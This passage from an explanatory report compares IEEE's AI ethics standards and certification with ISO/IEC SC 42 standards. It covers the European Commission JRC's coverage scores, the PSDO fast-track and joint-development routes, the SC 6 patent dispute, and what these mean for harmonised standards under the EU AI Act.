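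CertifAIEd begins with an analysis of a product's possible harms and benefits, which determines the criteria that apply. The IEEE has sets of criteria for accountability, transparency and bias. The assessor examines documents that make a "case for ethics", and can recommend improvements as well as pass or fail the product. These criteria are separate from the P7000 standards, so a CertifAIEd certificate does not mean that a product conforms to IEEE 7003, for example.

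For audits against ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 has written a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for the bodies that carry them out.

The company in the hiring example could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still use a system with a selection ratio of 0.5. The certificate would show that the company has procedures for managing such problems, not that this system treats applicants fairly. A CertifAIEd assessor would look at the hiring system itself, but might not examine the data closely. Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed the 2019 version of the bias criteria and found that it covered training data only superficially.

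Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that language models change so often that a product certificate might lose its value soon after the developer receives it. They thought certifying the organisation might be preferable. A cautious buyer could reasonably ask for both kinds of certificate.

### What the European Commission's researchers found

Soler Garrido and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Their study of January 2023 is the most detailed comparison of the two sets of documents. They wanted to know which IEEE documents could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. They examined eight:

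- IEEE 7000 and drafts of 7001 and 7003
- IEEE 7010, on human well-being
- a draft of IEEE 2841, on evaluating deep learning
- the IEEE's three sets of certification criteria

Two experts reviewed each document separately with the same questionnaire, and then met to agree on a result. They scored how well it covered the relevant parts of the proposed law, from 0 to 1. Other experts then compared the most relevant documents with work by ISO and the IEC. These are the scores for the three standards that the JRC considered most valuable:

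| Requirement in the proposed AI Act | 7000 | 7001 draft | 7003 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

A dash means that the reviewers did not score that requirement, usually because the document had little on it.

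The IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001, has the lowest of the three scores for transparency. The proposed law listed information that instructions for use had to contain, whereas IEEE 7001 is mostly about understanding a system's behaviour. The JRC suggested that ISO/IEC 12792, then at an early stage, might help fill this gap.

The scores are expert judgements and come with advice not to rely on them alone. They measure how well a text fits a proposed European law, not whether companies that follow the text build fairer or safer systems.

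The JRC found that the IEEE documents helped fill gaps on bias, human oversight and record-keeping. IEEE 7000 also added a product-level view of risk, which was missing from ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on risk management. That guidance deals mainly with risks to organisations, such as the company that makes the care robot, while IEEE 7000 starts with the robot and the people around it.

The researchers recommended that Europe's standards bodies:

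- treat IEEE 7003 as a priority source on bias
- draw on IEEE 7001 for record-keeping and human oversight, giving priority to realistic levels of transparency
- consider IEEE 7000 for risk management, but extend it beyond the design stage and give priority to the health, safety and fundamental rights that the law protects

They also called for common terminology on risk, transparency and bias. A company that uses both sets of documents would otherwise have to translate between them.

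SC 42 has caught up considerably since then. In January 2023, the IEEE was well ahead on bias, and SC 42's document on the subject, TS 12791, was little more than an outline. TS 12791 came out in October 2024 and the finished IEEE 7003 in January 2025. SC 42 has also published ISO/IEC 12792 on transparency, TS 6254 on explanations and TS 8200 on keeping AI systems controllable. The JRC had found that this last part of human oversight was largely missing from the documents it reviewed. By June 2026, SC 42's guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, and its logging standard were both final draft international standards (FDIS).

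European standards bodies have adopted some of this work. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) appeared less than two weeks after the ISO/IEC original, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 12792 came out in the same month as the international one. SC 42 prepared both texts with the European committee on AI.

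## How can an IEEE document become an ISO/IEC one?

The IEEE can submit a finished standard to ISO and the IEC, whose member countries then vote on it, or it can write a new standard jointly with one of their committees. The IEEE used the first route in 2022 for IEEE 7000, its standard on ethics in system design. SC 42 doesn't appear to have adopted any IEEE standard, but the IEEE can still influence what SC 42 writes.

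### Influence without adoption

In June 2026 ISO listed the IEEE as one of 26 Category A liaisons of SC 42, up from 17 in September 2024. As a liaison, the IEEE can read the committee's documents, comment on drafts, propose projects and appoint experts to working groups. It can't vote, so it can't block a text it opposes.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, experts from the IEEE act in a personal capacity, as national experts do, so their views are not the IEEE's official position. Working groups operate by consensus, and IEEE experts can argue about wording on equal terms with national experts.

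Some people and organisations take part in both IEEE and ISO/IEC work. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a member on the IEEE's AI committee and is also a Category C liaison of SC 42. Such double roles can be awkward. For example, *Minutes of IEEE 802 JTC1 Standing Committee hybrid in Jan 2023* (Randall, 2023) records a case from SC 6, JTC 1's telecommunications subcommittee. David Law, who chairs the IEEE's Ethernet group, was attending an SC 6 meeting for the British national body and preferred not to present the IEEE's report there as well.

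SC 42 could also cite an IEEE standard or reuse parts of it. In the *ISO/IEEE Partner Standards Development Organization (PSDO) Cooperation Agreement* (2007), ISO and the IEEE agree to use each other's standards as normative references where appropriate. A normative reference is a document that readers need to apply the standard that cites it. An ISO committee covered by the agreement can copy definitions, figures or data from an IEEE standard if the IEEE gives written permission.

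Finally, SC 42 lists OCEANIS, the Open Community for Ethics in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, among its collaborations. OCEANIS is a forum for organisations interested in standards for such systems, and the IEEE takes part in it. The committee gives no details about the collaboration, so it is hard to tell whether OCEANIS has affected any SC 42 document.

### Fast-track adoption

Before 2008, the IEEE needed a country's help to get a standard into JTC 1. *Information on the "ISO/IEEE Partner Standards Development Organization (ISO/IEEE PSDO) Cooperation Agreement"* (Haasz and Thompson, 2008) describes the process for IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The committee's working groups gave their published standards to BSI, the British national body, which submitted them to JTC 1. ISO's edition then came out well after the IEEE's.

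The PSDO agreement, which ISO announced in 2008, lets the IEEE submit standards directly. If the IEEE wanted to turn IEEE 7003, its standard on algorithmic bias, into an ISO/IEC one, the fast-track procedure would go like this:

1. **Submission.** The IEEE sends the published standard to ISO's Secretary-General. The standard must already have global use and acceptance.
2. **Committee vote.** The relevant committee decides by simple majority whether the subject needs an international standard and whether this text should go to a ballot. The agreement allows 30 days, although SC 6 takes 60 in practice.
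3. **National vote.** All national bodies vote on the text as an FDIS, with the usual thresholds. They have five months, which leaves time for translation and public comment at home.
4. **Publication.** ISO prepares the final edition, and the IEEE approves the proof. Both organisations' names and logos go on the cover.

A committee can also start the process itself by inviting the IEEE to offer a particular standard.

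Fast-track adoption has no drafting stage. Countries can send comments with their votes, and IEEE 802 replies to the comments, but the vote is essentially on whether to accept a text that the IEEE has already finished.

The IEEE also keeps the copyright and much of the control over later versions. If the IEEE revises an adopted standard but doesn't submit the new version, or the ISO committee rejects that version, ISO withdraws its own edition unless the two organizations agree otherwise. To revise the standard on its own, ISO needs a separate agreement to reuse the IEEE's text.

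It isn't clear whether the agreement covers SC 42. The 2007 text names five JTC 1 subcommittees, including SC 6 and SC 7, but not SC 42, which did not exist yet. ISO's technical management board and the IEEE can add other fields. Haasz and Thompson described the agreement more broadly, as covering all IEEE standards submitted to ISO and JTC 1, so the omission is probably not a serious obstacle.

### Joint development

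The PSDO agreement also lets the IEEE and an ISO committee write a standard together. A national body proposes the project to the ISO committee, and the IEEE committee requests authorisation from its Standards Board. If both approve, they set up a joint group of experts and agree on who will lead it.

| | Fast-track adoption | Joint development |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Published IEEE standard | New project or existing IEEE work |
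| Who drafts | The IEEE | Experts from both sides |
| Early consultation | None at ISO | Three months of comments on both sides |
| Main ballots | IEEE first, then ISO | Both at the same stage |
| Copyright | IEEE | Shared |

Joint development gives countries a say in the wording, but it may also make the IEEE's side less open. One IEEE 802 reviewer, commenting on a copy of the agreement, called it "unusable in its current form". Others objected that a group of nominated experts contradicted the IEEE's tradition of openness, and that the working group would lose control of its own text.

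The complaint about nominated experts would matter for the P7000 series. A volunteer who joined an IEEE working group because no national body would appoint them might need a nomination after all.

SC 7 and the IEEE seem to be using this route now. In 2024 SC 7's members voted on a proposal by ISO/IEC/IEEE for a standard, numbered 25070, on quality engineering. In February 2025 the IEEE's Standards Board approved changes to a project numbered P25070, according to IEEE SA (2025). The matching numbers suggest these are one joint project.

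The IEC has a separate "dual logo" agreement with the IEEE. The original agreement of October 2002 let the IEEE submit existing standards to the IEC, and a 2008 addendum added joint development (Capkun, 2008, *IEEE and IEC expand standards co-development agreement*). This route leads to the IEC's own committees. The PSDO agreement is the more likely route into SC 42 because, for JTC 1's subcommittees, it applies to ISO and the IEC together.

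### How IEEE 7000 became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000

The IEEE's Standards Board approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021, and the IEEE published it that September. SC 7 then adopted it under the fast-track procedure. The ISO/IEC edition came out in November 2022, 17 months after the IEEE's approval.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) has a new cover and foreword but otherwise reproduces the IEEE's document, including the names of the 77 people who voted in the IEEE's ballot. The standard passed two votes, one by individuals and one by countries. The IEEE still holds the copyright.

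There appears to be no public record of how the countries voted. The foreword doesn't explain why SC 7 handled the adoption, but there are several likely reasons. The IEEE committee that prepared the standard works on systems and software engineering, which is also SC 7's field. The PSDO agreement named SC 7 from the start. And IEEE 7000 describes a process for designing systems of any kind, with or without AI, so it fits the 24748 series on managing a system's life cycle.

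SC 42 therefore had no formal part in adopting the best-known IEEE standard on ethics in design, although its member countries could still vote on the final text.

### SC 42's indirect link through software testing

ISO's June 2026 catalogue of SC 42 documents contains no title that matches a P7000 standard. None of the drafts listed has an ISO/IEC/IEEE number, which would indicate adoption or joint development.

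SC 42 has an indirect link to the IEEE through its joint working group with SC 7 on testing AI systems. SC 7 and the IEEE jointly publish a software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. The working group took over a document that began as part 11 of that series and turned it into part 2 of a new series, ISO/IEC 42119. According to SC 42's business plan, the experts wanted a series for people who work on AI, not only for professional testers.

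Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, has been published. Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached the approval stage by June 2026. The group is also working on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and on assessing generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text.

The IEEE's influence here is limited. The series the group started from carries the IEEE's name, but the business plan lists part 11 with only an ISO/IEC number. The new series has no IEEE number either, and it covers testing in general rather than ethics.

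### The patent dispute in SC 6

A standard can require patented technology. A Wi-Fi chip maker, for example, may need licences from several patent holders before it can follow the standard. The IEEE therefore asks patent holders for a letter of assurance. In a negative letter, the holder doesn't commit to licensing the patent on the terms the IEEE's policy requires.

Negative letters are a problem for ISO because it has its own patent policy and seeks its own assurances. If a patent holder gives none, ISO could publish a standard that companies can't be sure of using legally.

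By late 2021, the problem was holding up several Wi-Fi standards in SC 6. In March 2023, the leader of an SC 6 working group proposed suspending all new FDIS ballots under the PSDO agreement. Canada submitted an analysis arguing that SC 6 didn't need to act. According to Randall, IEEE participants considered it a matter for ISO.

SC 6 passed two resolutions at its meeting in Vienna later that month. One asked ISO's Central Secretariat to report on the status of several Wi-Fi standards with negative letters. The other asked it to consider two changes:

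- The IEEE should tell ISO about any negative letters before a ballot begins.
- Standards with negative letters should not enter the fast-track procedure at all.

In an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary website, a longstanding critic welcomed the resolutions as a defeat for the IEEE. He blamed the negative letters on the IEEE's 2015 patent policy, which he said benefited large technology companies and harmed innovation. He also accused the IEEE of "tricking" ISO by not mentioning the letters. The IEEE changed the policy again at the start of 2023.

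The IEEE's own account is less dramatic than the article's. *Minutes of IEEE 802 JTC1 Standing Committee mixed-mode meeting in May 2023* (Randall, 2023) reports that SC 6 passed the second resolution over objections from the United States and Britain. The article attributes the resolutions to JTC 1 as a whole and says they "prevent" adoption, although the second only asked ISO to consider a change.

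The critic was largely right about the effect, though. Randall noted that the second resolution was "seemingly being enforced". SC 6's committee manager had cancelled the first ballot on a revision of the Ethernet standard, which stopped the adoption of all Ethernet standards for the time being. The Wi-Fi group decided not to submit anything more until ISO and IEEE staff had resolved the dispute. Participants who asked about the plan learned only that the staff were working on it and were frustrated too.

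IEEE staff later described a less restrictive procedure. In an undated email, *Submission of IEEE Standards to ISO for Adoption*, Haasz explains that the IEEE may submit a standard despite negative letters but should tell ISO about them. ISO then asks the patent holders for assurances under its own policy. If it doesn't get them, adoption is unlikely to go ahead.

When the Ethernet revision finally had its first ballot in 2024, the Chinese national body still wanted a stricter rule and commented that negative letters should disqualify a standard from the PSDO process.

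### Is the route still open?

Fast-track adoption slowed but didn't stop. *IEEE 802 LAN/MAN Standards Committee Electronic Meeting Minutes* (Kochuparambil, 2025) reports that 111 IEEE 802 standards had completed the process by May 2025, although the figures for the individual groups add up to 115. Two of them passed their FDIS ballots that February. Adoption of Wi-Fi standards was still stalled, with none in progress, and the committee asked the Wi-Fi group's chair to draft a proposal for resuming it.

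The Ethernet revision, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Telecommunications and exchange between information technology systems* (2026), went to an FDIS ballot in March 2026, almost four years after the IEEE approved the text.

The IEC's route also works. IEC/IEEE 60802, a standard for industrial networks, passed its final IEC vote unanimously on 1 May 2026 (Proell, 2026, *Status Update IEC/IEEE 60802*). It was on sale by July (Proell, 2026, *IEC/IEEE 60802 Status update and Report of relevant topics*).

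An IEEE standard can move forward in SC 6 committee votes with the support of only a few countries. In the first ballot on the Ethernet revision, seven countries voted in favour, one against, and eleven abstained. Another networking standard, IEEE 802.1DC, passed with eight in favour, none against and ten abstentions. Since abstentions don't count, both results were clear majorities.

This suggests that the IEEE could still submit another P7000 standard, but that is an inference from networking standards and the single case of IEEE 7000. Patents would probably be less of an obstacle than for the Wi-Fi standards, because the P7000 standards mostly describe processes and documentation, which are less likely than radio techniques to depend on patents. SC 7 also adopted IEEE 7000 while the Wi-Fi standards were on hold, and IEEE staff suggested in 2023 that the problem might be confined to SC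 6.

Overlap could be a bigger difficulty. If the IEEE offered IEEE 7003 to SC 42, the committee would first have to decide whether it needed an international standard on bias. Some countries might well say no, since SC 42 already has its own technical specification on treating bias. A standard on a subject that SC 42 has barely touched, such as machines that imitate empathy, might stand a better chance.

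### Why adoption matters in Europe

Whose logo is on a standard makes little difference to many users, but it can matter a great deal in the European Union, where a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law's requirements. In a 2025 draft letter to the head of IEEE SA, *Current status of ISO/IEC/IEEE PSDO agreement*, Gilb uses Wi-Fi to explain the problem.

A manufacturer of radio equipment that follows a harmonised standard can check its own product and declare that it complies. Without such a standard, it has to pay an independent assessor, called a notified body, and wait for approval. According to Gilb, the European Commission will not cite a harmonised standard that has a normative reference to an IEEE document, because it accepts such references only to documents from three European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) and three international ones (ISO,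 the IEC and the ITU).

This caused trouble for Wi-Fi 6E, which uses the 6 GHz band. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had written a standard for such equipment with a normative reference to IEEE 802.11ax. The Commission told ETSI that it would either not cite the standard or cite it with restrictions. Manufacturers then had to go to notified bodies, and ETSI had to revise its standard to avoid the reference. If ISO had adopted 802.11ax, one of the standards involved in the patent dispute, ETSI could have kept the reference.

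The EU's Regulation 1025/2012 on standardisation recognises the same six organisations. It defines a harmonised standard as a European standard that the Commission has requested, so even an ISO/IEC standard needs a European edition before it can be harmonised. The regulation doesn't explicitly state the ban on references that Gilb describes. The ban seems to come from how the Commission assesses standards before citing them.

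The AI Act works the same way. A high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But the comparison with Wi-Fi is limited, because the provider of a hiring system can generally assess its own system with or without a harmonised standard. Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless they apply harmonised standards or common specifications adopted by the Commission.

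If the Commission treats AI standards as it treated Wi-Fi, a harmonised European standard could cite ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 as a normative reference but not IEEE 7003, even though both began as IEEE standards. The drafters could still list IEEE 7003 as background reading. To make any IEEE 7003 requirement binding on users of the European standard, they would have to copy it into the text with the IEEE's permission or write their own version.
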